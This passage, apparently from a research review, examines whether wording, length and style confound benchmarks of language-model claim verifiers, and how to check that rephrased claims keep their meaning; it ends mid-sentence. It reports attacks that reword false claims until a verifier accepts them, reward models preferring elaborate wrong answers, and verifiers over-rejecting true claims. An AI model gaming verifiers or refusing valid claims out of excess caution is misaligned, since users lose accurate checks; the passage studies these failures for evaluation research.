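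In a related test elsewhere in his study, Jeffries kept a false answer fixed and showed verifiers either the incomplete tool output or a fuller version. For three of the four types of omission he tested, all 90 verdicts changed from acceptance to rejection. The fuller version supplied missing facts, so this is evidence about the tool output's content, not its style.

### Consistency and faithfulness in SemEval-2024 Task 2

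In SemEval-2024 Task 2, Jullien and colleagues combined rewordings that keep the truth of a statement with edits that reverse it. From 500 test statements about clinical trials, they made 5,000 altered versions. Some were paraphrases or contradictions, some changed a number or its units, and some had a medical definition attached. They scored systems in two ways, where f is 1 if a system accepts a statement and 0 if it rejects it:

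- **Consistency** is the average of 1 − |f(original) − f(altered)| over alterations that keep the label. It is the share of verdicts that stay the same, whether or not they are correct.
- **Faithfulness** is the average of |f(original) − f(altered)| over alterations that reverse the label, counting only statements whose original version the system judged correctly. It is the share of verdicts that change when they should.

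Neither consistency nor faithfulness is enough alone. A system that accepts everything has perfect consistency and zero faithfulness. A system that rejects any statement reworded by ChatGPT could score very high on faithfulness, because the contradictions are all false, but its consistency would fall because it would also reject paraphrases of true statements it had accepted.

Two systems had almost the same F1 on the original statements, 0.69 and 0.70, but their faithfulness scores were 0.90 and 0.28, a difference that F1 alone would not have shown. Average consistency across the 25 systems was 0.67, so about a third of verdicts changed after an edit meant to preserve the meaning.

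Some of those changes may have been justified. One example in the paraphrasing prompt rewrites a statement that a trial specifies no age range as the weaker claim that patients aged 30 to 60 can be eligible. Jullien and colleagues corrected the model's output by hand, but a prompt like this makes errors more likely.

The attached definitions are the closest thing to a test of length. They added 15 to 20 tokens, nearly doubling the average statement. Jullien and colleagues treated them as harmless because they are true and have no bearing on the trial. But under the closed-world assumption, a verifier should reject any statement whose definition the trial report does not support. The published scores also combine the definitions with the paraphrases, so the effect of length cannot be isolated from them.

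### Crossing style with correctness in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from *When Verification Fails*, tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Each correct and incorrect answer appears in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. A reward model passes a comparison if it scores the correct answer higher, so guessing would pass about 50% of them.

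They grouped the comparisons by which answer had the more elaborate style:

| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Incorrect answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average score of the models tested, yet it did worse than guessing when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. SOLAR tended to favor the less elaborate answer. A benchmark whose correct answers were usually longer would have overstated Skywork's ability and understated SOLAR's.

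In the chat questions, detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens and detailed correct ones 351, so some effect of length remains in the "same style" column. The concise chat answers average only 40 tokens. GPT-4o made them by summarising the detailed versions, so they differ from those versions in content as well as length.

A similar grid would work for claim verification if the verifier scored how well the evidence supports each claim. For each combination of styles, the AUC would measure how well the scores rank true claims above false ones. When both claims have the same style, the AUC measures discrimination. If it falls when long false claims are compared with plain true ones, and rises when the styles are swapped, then long wording raises the verifier's scores whether or not the claim is true.

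## The compositional-claims benchmark and its two rephrasing tests

Liu and colleagues published *When Verification Fails* in April 2026 to test whether language models check only the most prominent part of a claim. Their main evidence is the accuracy gap between ordinary false claims and a new set of harder ones. They also ran two small rephrasing tests to see whether wording could be responsible for the gap.

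### A shortcut that standard negatives cannot reveal

Suppose a claim has parts c₁ to cₖ, where c₁ is the most prominent, and let s(cᵢ) be 1 if the evidence supports part i and 0 otherwise. A full check under the closed-world assumption accepts the claim only if s(cᵢ) = 1 for every part. The suspected shortcut accepts it whenever s(c₁) = 1.

| Claim | Most prominent part | Another part | Full check | Shortcut |
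|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Supported | Supported | Accept | Accept |
| Standard negative | Contradicted | Supported | Reject | Reject |
| Adversarial negative | Supported | Contradicted | Reject | Accept |

The two procedures disagree only in the last row. A verifier that used the shortcut could therefore get a perfect score on a benchmark made up of true claims and standard negatives.

Liu and colleagues also blame training tasks for the shortcut. They argue that a model succeeds at most of these tasks by finding any one piece of supporting evidence, whereas a full check needs support for every part of the claim.

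Two of the same researchers, Rao and Callison-Burch, found a different tendency in a smaller verifier. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning and then categorized its errors. On scientific claims, 41.4% of the errors came from excessive caution, meaning that the model rejected claims unless the document explicitly supported every component. For example, it rejected a true claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. Verifiers can thus go wrong on scientific text in ways other than the shortcut, and a model with this opposite tendency would do well on adversarial negatives.

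### The source claims

The benchmark takes its claims from three existing datasets: NLI4CT for clinical trials, SciTab for tables in computer science papers, and SciVer for charts.

| Dataset | Typical errors in the standard negatives | Adversarial negatives generated | Kept after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI4CT | Changes to numbers, vocabulary, meaning or syntax | 242 | 203 (83.9%) |
| SciTab | Wrong calculations, values or approximations | 230 | 200 (87.0%) |
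| SciVer | Invented or misassigned values, reversed relationships | 213 | 180 (84.5%) |

The chart claims best fit the idea of an easy standard negative. Liu and colleagues took them from a subset of *SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) designed to need only one piece of information.

The table claims fit less well. For *SCITAB*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023) made false claims by asking InstructGPT to reverse the meaning of real sentences "with minimum edits", which should keep length and style close to the original. But in a sample of 100 claims of all types, verification took an average of 4.76 steps, such as finding a cell or comparing two numbers, and 86% of the claims needed at least three. In another sample, of 60 refuted claims, 41.7% contained a wrong calculation and only 8.3% a simple mismatch in values. Some of the table claims that serve as standard negatives therefore already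 require a verifier to combine facts.

For the clinical trials, the standard negatives come from the altered statements that Jullien and colleagues made for SemEval-2024. Their test set contains 1,776 statements altered to contradict the original, 1,500 paraphrases, and 1,500 statements with a medical definition attached. A paraphrase of a false statement is still false, so it could also serve as a standard negative. Liu and colleagues mention lexical and syntactic changes among their standard negatives, which suggests that some of these claims already varied in wording before any rephrasing test.

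### Corrupting one step of a reasoning graph

To produce an adversarial negative, Liu and colleagues started with a true claim and had a language model map the evidence behind it as a graph with three layers:

- **Observations** are literal statements from the evidence, with no arithmetic, comparison or inference.
- **Context** statements describe how the observations relate to each other. Each must draw on at least two observations.
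- **Interpretation** statements describe what the context implies. Each must draw on at least two context statements.

Everything in the graph was supposed to be true at this stage. The generating model then chose one context or interpretation statement, made it false with as small a change as possible, and wrote a claim that followed from the false version. The prompt barred it from altering the observations, reversing a number or using outside knowledge, and required it to check that the claim sounded plausible and that no single sentence or observation could refute it.

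One chart in the benchmark plots the accuracy of several image models at nine noise levels. The true claim is about a single level, where one model scores about 0.37 and the baseline about 0.22. In the graph, an interpretation statement limits this advantage to that level. In the corrupted statement, the advantage is typical of most of the range, and the resulting claim is that the model keeps a "substantial and consistent" advantage of similar size across the noise levels.

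The true claim has 24 words and the false one 36, a much larger difference than the six words in the breast-cancer example. The false claim also replaces all three figures in the original (the two scores and the difference between them) with words such as "substantial", "consistent" and "most". A standard negative with a wrong score gives the verifier a number to compare with the chart, but here the verifier must first decide how much an advantage can vary and still count as consistent.

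Vagueness is therefore another possible confound, alongside length and formality. In the persuasion experiments by Leite and colleagues, vague wording got more false claims past a verifier that had evidence than any other technique did. Making a standard negative longer and more formal does not test for this effect if the wrong number stays in the claim.

The graph also does not guarantee that refuting a claim requires several pieces of evidence. In the breast-cancer example, the corrupted context statement originally combined two observations, but the restriction to Japanese women came from only one of them.

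### Validation by one author

One author checked all 685 generated claims and kept 583. For each claim, the author saw the evidence, the reasoning graph, the corrupted statement and the final wording, and judged whether the claim was clearly false and the corruption valid. Most of the discarded claims were ambiguous. A smaller number were generation errors, typically claims that were compatible with the evidence.

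Removing ambiguous claims makes the benchmark fairer to the models. But someone who has already seen the intended error may find a claim more clearly false than a reader who has to look for the error. The author had expertise in computer science, which suits the tables and charts. For the trials, the author checked only whether claims were consistent with the text, not whether they were medically valid. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that several annotators would have made the labels more reliable.

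Even a few wrong labels could produce a small accuracy gap. Suppose a verifier rejects 90% of false claims of either kind and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones. If 5% of the adversarial negatives were actually true, its measured accuracy on them would be 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5%. The gap would be 3.5 points, even though the verifier rejects both kinds of false claim at the same rate.

### The accuracy gaps

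Liu and colleagues tested eight models on the three datasets. Every model did worse on the adversarial negatives in every dataset, by 2.0 to 26.7 percentage points. Label errors alone could plausibly explain the smallest gaps but not the largest.

Some good results reflect caution more than thorough checking. Liu and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on adversarial negatives to its general readiness to reject claims.

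They also tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on the table claims, varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, rejected 86.5% of the standard negatives but only 27% of the adversarial ones, a gap of 59.5 points. The gap narrowed steadily as model size increased and was 8 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. At temperature 1, the smallest model had no gap.

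Liu and colleagues explain the large gap by arguing that, without randomness, a small model's strong bias toward accepting claims determines its answers. This explanation is incomplete, because a model strongly biased toward accepting everything would not reject 86.5% of the standard negatives. The model must be responding to some difference between the standard and adversarial negatives. That difference could be the hidden violations, but it could also be the wording, since InstructGPT wrote the standard negatives for this dataset and GPT-5-mini wrote the adversarial ones. The gap's disappearance at temperature 1 is also hard to interpret, because *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found that changing the temperature can alter both a model's threshold and how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

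Claims written by people provide some independent evidence that combining facts is hard. The full SciVer benchmark includes claims that require a verifier to combine several sources. In tests by Wang and colleagues, all six proprietary models were 3.8 to 5.8 points less accurate on these claims than on claims that need one piece of information. Experts wrote both kinds of claim, so a language model's writing style could not have caused the difference. But these figures combine true and false claims, and the claims that draw on several sources may also be longer.

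### What the prompting results add

The five prompts moved Gemini 3.0 Flash along a single ROC curve, but even the strictest left its accuracy lower on adversarial negatives than on standard ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that prompts change a model's threshold but cannot overcome a limit on its reasoning.

Other work makes the part about thresholds plausible. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied the same signal detection formulas to refusals of unsafe requests and found that system prompts affected how readily models refused more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found that training models to follow instructions also mostly shifts the threshold. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that safety training made Claude more cautious, which they did not test directly.

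The part about reasoning is less well supported. The prompts changed the instructions but not the claims. If vague or official wording made the adversarial negatives look better supported, Gemini would face the same trade-off between rejecting false claims and accepting true ones, and its results could lie on the same curve. The curve shows that a prompt cannot easily remove the difficulty, but not whether the difficulty comes from the logic or the wording.

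Training did not remove it either. Liu and colleagues used supervised training and reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on examples that required combining facts. The model became more likely to reject claims in general but did not reason better about them.

A language model scored the verifiers' written reasoning about clinical-trial claims for thoroughness. Claude scored highest, followed by GPT-5-mini and then Gemini, which matches the order of their accuracy on adversarial negatives. These scores are only a rough guide, because their average rank correlation with one person's independent scores for 50 pieces of reasoning was 0.47.

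A verifier can correctly reject an answer without finding the mistake in it. In a further experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered 198 graduate-level science questions and then checked its own answers. It rejected 75 of its wrong answers but identified the actual mistake in only 19 of them. When Liu and colleagues told it to apply the closed-world rule, it rejected 88 wrong answers and found the mistake in 24, so most of the additional rejections still missed the actual mistake. Accuracy in a rephrasing test has the same limitation, since a verifier could reject both versions of a false claim without finding the violation in either.

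### The lengthening test

To test whether wording explains the accuracy gap, Liu and colleagues took 50 standard negatives from each dataset and rewrote them in a longer, more formal style, aiming to keep the assertion and the error. They reasoned that if wording caused the gap, accuracy on the rewritten claims should fall by a similar amount.

They report that accuracy on the rewritten claims closely tracked accuracy on the originals in all three datasets. The results appear in a chart, but the accompanying description omits the accuracy figures, the average claim length before and after rewriting, and the names of the rewriting model and the verifiers. A reader therefore cannot tell from the description whether the rewritten claims were as long as the adversarial negatives, or whether the verifiers included the small Qwen3 model with the 59.5-point gap.

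The result is still useful evidence against a simple length explanation. If longer and more formal wording were enough to produce Gemini's 12.7-point gap on the clinical-trial claims, rewriting 50 standard negatives in the adversarial style should have caused about six more errors. The largest gap, 26.7 points, would correspond to about 13 more errors. Changes of either size would be hard to miss in a chart. The smallest gap, 2 points, would correspond to only one more error, so the test provides almost no evidence about it.

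Liu and colleagues overstate this result when they write that it "proves that surface form does not explain the gap". The test counts against the idea that length and formality reduce a verifier's accuracy on every kind of false claim by about the size of the gap. But the test included only standard negatives, and wording could have little effect on easy claims and more on hard ones.

This objection is weaker for the table claims, because many of their standard negatives take several steps to check. If longer wording generally interfered with multi-step checking, some effect should have appeared there. The objection is stronger for the chart claims, which need only one piece of information to check.

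"Surface form" also covers more than length and formality. In the chart example, the rewriting introduced vague terms and removed exact figures, though it was not designed to do either. These changes could partly explain the result.

### The change-of-writer test

The other rephrasing test covered the adversarial negatives, which GPT-5-mini had written. GPT-5-mini was also one of the verifiers, so familiarity with its own style might have affected its results. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Flash rephrase 50 adversarial negatives from each dataset without changing their logical content. GPT-5-mini and Gemini then judged both versions.

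| Dataset | Verifier | GPT-5-mini's wording | Gemini's wording | Net change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI4CT | GPT-5-mini | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| NLI4CT | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| SciTab | GPT-5-mini | 82% | 74% | −4 |
| SciTab | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 70% | 72% | +1 |
| SciVer | GPT-5-mini | 66% | 78% | +6 |
| SciVer | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 70% | 66% | −2 |

Across all 150 claims, the changes nearly cancel out. GPT-5-mini was right about 117 claims in its own wording and 119 in Gemini's, while Gemini was right about 108 and 107. Liu and colleagues concluded that GPT-5-mini's familiarity with its own style had not inflated its results, and the totals support this for the benchmark as a whole.

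The results for individual datasets are less stable. On the chart claims, rephrasing turned a 4-point lead for Gemini into a 12-point lead for GPT-5-mini. On the table claims, it cut GPT-5-mini's lead from 12 points to 2. A change of 12 points is about as large as Gemini's accuracy gap on the clinical-trial claims. Liu and colleagues say that GPT-5-mini appears more sensitive than Gemini to changes in style.

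Some of these changes may be random, and Gemini's rephrasing may have made some errors easier or harder to spot. The identical scores on the clinical-trial claims could also result from changes in both directions that cancelled out, although Liu and colleagues take them to show no effect.

Every claim in this test is false, so a model that trusted its own style would accept more of its own claims and score lower on them. Liu and colleagues expected such a model to score higher. GPT-5-mini scored lower on its own chart claims and higher on its own table claims. A third dataset showed no net change, so the test does not clearly support either kind of bias.

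The two tests weakly suggest that wording matters more for adversarial negatives than for standard ones. The comparison is loose because the rewriting instructions differed, and the verifiers may have too. Liu and colleagues deliberately made claims longer and more formal in the lengthening test, but in the change-of-writer test they replaced one language model's style with another's, without a stated target for length or tone.

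Neither test included short, plain versions of the adversarial negatives. For example, the 36-word chart claim could become "The model beats the baseline by about 0.15 mAP at most noise levels" (mAP is the accuracy measure on the chart). This invented version makes roughly the same false generalisation in 13 words and gives the verifier a number to check. If models rejected such claims much more often than the originals, wording would explain a substantial part of the gap. If they accepted both equally often, the case for a reasoning failure would be considerably stronger.

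## Checking that a rephrased claim still says the same false thing

The lengthening test by Liu and colleagues works only if the 150 rewritten standard negatives make the same false assertions as the originals, and they report no check of this. Rewriting models change meanings, and some changes lower the measured accuracy while others raise it.

### How a rewrite drifts

The table shows five invented rewrites of the claim that patients must have a tumour larger than 5 cm. The trial sets the limit at 2 cm and excludes patients who have already been treated for breast cancer.

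| Change | Rewritten claim | Correct verdict | Effect on measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | Patients must have a primary tumour. | Accept | Lowers it |
| Added hedge | Patients may need a tumour larger than 5 cm. | Reject, but less clearly | Probably lowers it |
| Vaguer number | Patients must have a tumour at least a few centimetres across. | Unclear | Probably lowers it |
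| New fact | Patients must have a tumour larger than 5 cm and have had breast-cancer treatment. | Reject, for two reasons | Raises it |
| Silent correction | Patients must have a tumour larger than 2 cm. | Accept | Lowers it |

The answer key still lists "reject" for every claim, even if rephrasing has corrected one. A verifier that rightly accepts the corrected claim is marked wrong, so the new wording appears to lower accuracy. If rephrasing instead adds a new false fact, the verifier has a second reason to reject the claim, which can hide a real loss of accuracy.

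All the changes except the new fact weaken the claim, meaning that the original implies the rewrite. Even the silent correction does this, since a rule that tumours must be larger than 5 cm implies that they must be larger than 2 cm. A true claim stays true when weakened, but adding a fact that the evidence doesn't support makes it false under the closed-world assumption.

It is hard to say how often rewriting models silently correct false claims. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false statements, both alone and inside a routine task that discouraged extra comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the statements when they were alone and 10.0% when they were inside a task. Qwen3.5-Plus corrected 98.7% and 79.7%. Some of these corrections may have been open rather than silent, and a researcher would notice an open correction in a rewritten claim.

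The models could also use general knowledge to detect those errors, whereas a model given only the 5 cm claim cannot determine the trial's limit. Withholding the evidence from the rewriting model therefore removes most of the risk for claims like this one, though not for claims about famous people or places.

### Similarity scores and entailment

The easiest check converts both claims into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and keeps the rewrite if the two embeddings are similar enough. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

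The similarity score often reflects how many words changed. Reversing a claim may take one word, while faithfully rewriting it in a formal style may change most of its words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only in "may" and "may very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a filter from a working software system that was meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. It caught none of 56 harmful edits. One edit turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and got a similarity score of 0.96, far above the cut-off of 0.60. The filter did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". Either kind of change could alter the meaning of the 5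 cm claim when it is rephrased.

On Frias's small test sets, the two best embedding models distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both changed a similar number of words (AUC 0.79 to 0.90). But the best threshold changed with the amount of rewording, so no single threshold worked well. Filtering by similarity can also remove good rewrites. Leite and colleagues decided against using the similarity metric BERTScore as a filter because it often gave low scores to rewrites that had kept their label.

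An entailment check uses a model trained on natural language inference to test whether the original implies the rewrite and whether the rewrite implies the original. Both tests are needed because the four weakening changes in the table fail only the second, and the change that adds a new fact fails only the first.

A perfect entailment model would catch all five, but real ones can be unreliable on unfamiliar text. The one Frias tested had an AUC of 0.83 on one set of edits and 0.53, close to chance, on a set from a separate writing session. The second set had only 40 items, so the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.36 to 0.71). An entailment model also does much the same job as the verifier under test, so wording that misleads one may mislead the other.

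### Comparing extracted facts

AtomEval, an evaluation protocol from April 2026, compares the facts in two claims instead of their wording. It is designed for attacks in which a language model rewords a refuted claim until a verifier accepts it. AtomEval breaks each claim into units with a subject, a relation, an object and a modifier. The 5 cm claim might become "patients", "must have", "a primary tumour" and "larger than 5 cm" (an invented example). Silently correcting the claim would change the modifier, dropping the qualifier would remove it, and adding a fact would create another unit.

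One of its measures, core distortion, is the share of the original units that are missing from the rewrite:

core distortion = 1 − |A ∩ A′| / |A|

A is the set of units in the original claim, and A′ is the set in the rewrite. Other measures record contradictions within the rewrite, topics found in neither the claim nor the evidence, and details copied from the evidence. A rewrite that changes a relation is immediately invalid.

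The usual attack success rate (ASR) counts every rewrite that gets past the verifier. AtomEval's validity-aware version (VASR) counts only those that also preserve the original false assertion. The table shows AtomEval's results on refuted FEVER claims, averaged across five attack methods.

| Rewriting model | ASR | VASR | Share of successes that changed the claim (range across methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
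| GPT-4 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 22% (14% to 33%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.5% | 24.0% | 28% (6% to 49%) |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 20.6% | 42% (26% to 54%) |

Overall, about a third of the apparently successful attacks had changed the claim. Mistral looked like the most effective attacker until AtomEval removed its invalid rewrites, which put Qwen ahead. In a rephrasing control, researchers could similarly blame the verifier for a drop in accuracy that the rewriting model caused by changing the claim.

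The rewriting models in these attacks had access to the evidence, which makes corrections more likely. One invalid rewrite states that an album was "initially planned for release on October 31, 2007" but came out a day earlier. The model appears to have turned a wrong release date into a planned one and then added the right date.

AtomEval would need changes before it could serve as the check in a rephrasing control. Its validity test requires a rewrite to keep the original assertion but allows it to add information. In one example, a rewrite of the false claim that Sarah Hyland is a brand of hot dog adds that she is an American actress. The addition may not matter to an attacker, but in a control it gives the verifier a clue that the original lacked.

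The comparison also depends on extracting the units correctly. In testing their extractor, the developers counted a unit as correct if its embedding similarity to a human-written one exceeded 0.8, but a unit with the wrong number might well pass that test. They acknowledge that AtomEval does not fully capture implicit contradictions or errors that take several steps to find. It is therefore better suited to standard negatives than to the adversarial negatives in *When Verification Fails*.

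### A second model as judge

A researcher can also ask another language model whether the meaning has changed, but the answer depends on what the model is asked. *When Claims Evolve* prompts a model to check whether a rewritten tweet conveys the same "main claim" as the original, so a rewrite can pass even if it changes something secondary.

In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) measured how well judges detect a known change. He altered one commitment in each of 80 passages, for instance changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged each passage with only that edit, and then a version in which Gemma 4 31B had reworded everything except the edited sentence. In a third condition, they judged the reworded version again with instructions to check qualifications, certainty, frequency and scope. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the altered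 passage.

| Judge | Edit alone | Edit in reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The edited sentence was identical in all three conditions, yet every judge missed it more often when the text around it had changed. DeepSeek approved one passage despite flagging that "often" had become "always", which it labeled a minor shift. A review of 24 reworded passages found possible further changes of meaning in 20 of them. Any such changes should have made the judges more likely to reject the passages, so they do not explain the extra approvals.

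This complicates a rephrasing control, which needs substantial rewording. A judge that performs well on small edits may miss the same errors in heavier rewrites, where detecting them matters most. However, the passages were 47 to 262 words long, and a change may be easier to notice in a single-sentence claim.

### A large dataset with a model judge

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used a language model to check nearly a million rewrites. Their dataset, FrameRef, starts with 191,817 claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote each claim in five framings, such as attributing it to an unnamed expert or presenting it as widely accepted. A second small model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, passed or failed each rewrite.

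The last two columns of the table give the average probability that two models assigned to "supports" when the claim was false. De Lima and colleagues had trained both models on 15,000 claims from the dataset.

| Framing | Pass rate | Average tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 21.4 | 52.9% | 61.3% |
| Authoritative | 97.2% | 28.0 | 56.9% | 65.3% |
| Consensus | 80.8% | 25.9 | 61.8% | 70.8% |
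| Emotional | 94.4% | 30.2 | 59.2% | 68.8% |
| Prestige | 91.3% | 28.5 | 49.5% | 73.8% |
| Sensationalist | 96.1% | 36.9 | 43.1% | 72.7% |

The pass rates probably overstate how many rewrites kept their meaning. The rewriting prompt prohibited new facts, but the judge's prompt allowed extra information that supported the framing, as long as the rewrite answered the same yes-or-no question. Rewriting can also weaken a claim. One sample claim is that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas, and its emotional version mentions only Texas. If the original had falsely named Houston, dropping the city would have made the claim true.

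De Lima and colleagues also ran a study with 120 people, but it tested whether framing affected how people judged the claims, not whether the model judge had been right to pass them. Framing significantly affected judgements of false claims (p = 0.038) but not of true ones (p = 0.23).

Every framing added tokens to the claims, from 21% more for consensus wording to 72% more for sensationalist wording, so comparing a framed claim with its original cannot separate the effect of framing from that of length. But length alone does not explain Llama's results, because consensus wording raised Llama's acceptance of false claims the most and sensationalist wording lowered it. All five framings raised Mistral's acceptance.

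These figures are weak evidence about claim verification, because the models had no evidence to check the claims against. Llama's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false claims) was 56.6% on the original claims, where guessing would give 50%.

The main experiment reduced the training penalty for accepting false claims in one framing, to make models more credulous about that framing. Doing this for authoritative claims raised Llama's average probability of "supports" on false authoritative claims from 56.9% to 62.2%. But the probability for the original wording rose about as much, from 52.9% to 58.5%, so the effect was hardly specific to the framing. Mistral tended to become less credulous instead.

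De Lima and colleagues then simulated a feed in which accepting a claim brought up similar ones. Llama's small shifts added up to clearly worse scores in this feed, but mostly disappeared when the claims arrived at random.

### Human annotation without the original

Human annotators can check a rewrite against the evidence without seeing the original claim, which prevents them from reading the original's error into a rewrite that no longer contains it. When Leite and colleagues had a sample of rewrites checked this way, 90.2% kept their labels.

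A rephrased claim can stay false for a different reason than the original. Suppose the original gives a limit of 5 cm and the evidence gives 2 cm. A blind annotator would still call the claim false if the rewrite changed the limit to 4 cm, or if it corrected the limit to 2 cm but added a false requirement that patients must have had earlier treatment. Annotators should therefore also mark the part that the evidence contradicts, so that the researcher can compare it with the intended violation.

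Annotators often disagree about whether a small change alters a claim's meaning. In the study by Wu and colleagues, four researchers compared 282 rewrites with their originals. Their agreement was low by one standard measure (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and much higher by another that is less affected when one answer dominates (0.71). They agreed that few rewrites changed the meaning but not on which ones did, so which rewrites pass a single annotator's check depends partly on the annotator.

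Checking only a small sample also leaves doubt about how many rewrites are invalid. If annotators check 50 and find no problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### Strict and loose filters

A strict filter removes more invalid rewrites but favours those that change little. In the annotations from Wu and colleagues, 90.0% of rewrites were consistent with the original when a model had inserted a single decorative word, compared with 74.5% when it had rewritten the whole claim to impress reviewers. FrameRef has a similar pattern. Authoritative framing can leave the claim intact and add a phrase such as "according to experts", and 97.2% of authoritative rewrites passed. Consensus framing asks the model to rephrase the statement as a claim of broad agreement, and 80.8% of those rewrites passed.

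The filter can also remove the rewrites most likely to affect a model. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, kept only paraphrases whose similarity to the original question was at least 0.90. Even among these, the models were slightly more likely to change their answers when the paraphrase was less similar (a correlation of −0.09 between similarity and changed answers). A stricter threshold would have removed some of the paraphrases with the largest effect, and the similarity score cannot show whether those answers changed because of the wording or the meaning.

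After filtering, the researcher has to measure length and formality again. If the standard negatives average 26 words and the adversarial ones 32, but the rewrites that pass the filter average 28, the control tests only a third of the difference in length. It is better to produce several rewrites of each claim and keep one that is valid and long enough than to loosen the filter.

The filter needs testing on good rewrites as well as bad ones. Kaliutau's checklist sharply reduced wrong approvals, but his test included no full-length paraphrases that should have passed. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed from the original only in a heading, which suggests it would also reject some valid rewrites.

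### How invalid rewrites limit the result

Suppose a share q of the rewritten false claims is invalid. If the verifier rejects a share a of the valid rewrites and b of the invalid ones, the measured accuracy is

A = (1 − q)a + qb

Suppose a verifier rejects 92% of false claims, however they are worded, and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones. If the rewriting model corrects 20% of the false claims without flagging them, they are still labeled false, and measured accuracy is 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 20% = 77.6%. That is a drop of 14.4 points even though wording has no effect on the verifier, and it is larger than Gemini's 12.7-point accuracy gap on the clinical-trial claims.

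Drift can mask less of a real loss in accuracy when measured accuracy is high. Suppose measured accuracy stays at 92%, but 20% of the rewrites have gained an obvious second error that the verifier always catches. Its accuracy on the valid rewrites is then 90%, so drift inflates the score by only 2 points. At a measured accuracy of 74%, about Gemini's score on the adversarial clinical-trial negatives, the same amount of drift could inflate the score by 6.5 points.

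This makes the missing validity check less damaging to the lengthening test than it first appears. Liu and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy on claims that models usually reject. If many rewrites had silently corrected those claims, accuracy would have visibly fallen. Rewrites that barely changed the wording would be a more serious problem. Their change-of-writer test is more vulnerable to drift in meaning, because it used adversarial negatives, which models reject less often.

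If a researcher knows the share of rewrites that are invalid (q) but not which ones they are, accuracy on the valid rewrites must lie between (A − q)/(1 − q) and A/(1 − q), capped at 100%, where A is the measured accuracy on all rewrites. If 10% of the rewrites are invalid and measured accuracy is 85%, the range is 83.3% to 94.4%. If accuracy on the original claims was 92%, the apparent 7-point loss could be anything from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 2.4.

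Checking every rewrite narrows this range. The researcher can then remove each invalid rewrite together with its original, so both versions of the test still cover the same claims.

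## Unintended changes made by the rewriting model

A model asked to lengthen a false claim can keep the same assertion but change more than the length. For example, given "Patients must have a tumour larger then 5 cm too take part" (an invented claim with two spelling mistakes), the model will probably add words, correct both mistakes and use its usual phrasing. If a verifier's verdict then changes, any of these differences could be the reason.

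*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the rewriting model's unintended changes by rewriting each text twice. The method was developed for reward models, but the same problem arises in claim verification.

### Three estimates of the effect of length

Let R(y) be the score of a text y, L(y) a lengthened version of it and S(y) a shortened one. The simplest estimate, which Reber and colleagues call naive, involves no rewriting:

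naive estimate = average R(y) over long texts − average R(y) over short texts

The naive estimate compares different texts, so it is also affected by any other differences between them. If the long texts in a dataset happen to be better written, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of good writing.

The other two estimates compare versions of the same text:

| Estimate | Text that was short | Text that was long |
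|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(L(y)) − R(y) | R(y) − R(S(y)) |
| Double rewrite | R(L(y)) − R(S(L(y))) | R(L(S(y))) − R(S(y)) |

The single-rewrite estimate compares an original with a rewrite, while the double-rewrite estimate compares two outputs of the rewriting model. If the model corrects spelling whenever it rewrites, both outputs have correct spelling and only their length should differ.

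Reber and colleagues report the average effect of lengthening the short texts and the average effect of the long texts' existing length, since the two can differ. They also report an overall effect, which weights each average by the number of texts in its group.

### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. In their model, a text has a length w (1 for long, 0 for short), features z that rewriting does not change (such as the topic), and features ξ that it may change (such as spelling).

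- **Direction does not matter.** The rewriting model produces the same distribution of ξ whether it lengthens or shortens. It may fix every typo or only some, provided it fixes them equally often in both directions.
- **The effects add up.** The score is a sum, R = g(w, z) + h(ξ), so good spelling is worth the same in a long text as in a short one. (The prompt, which stays fixed, may affect both terms.)

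For a short text, the single-rewrite estimate then has the expected value

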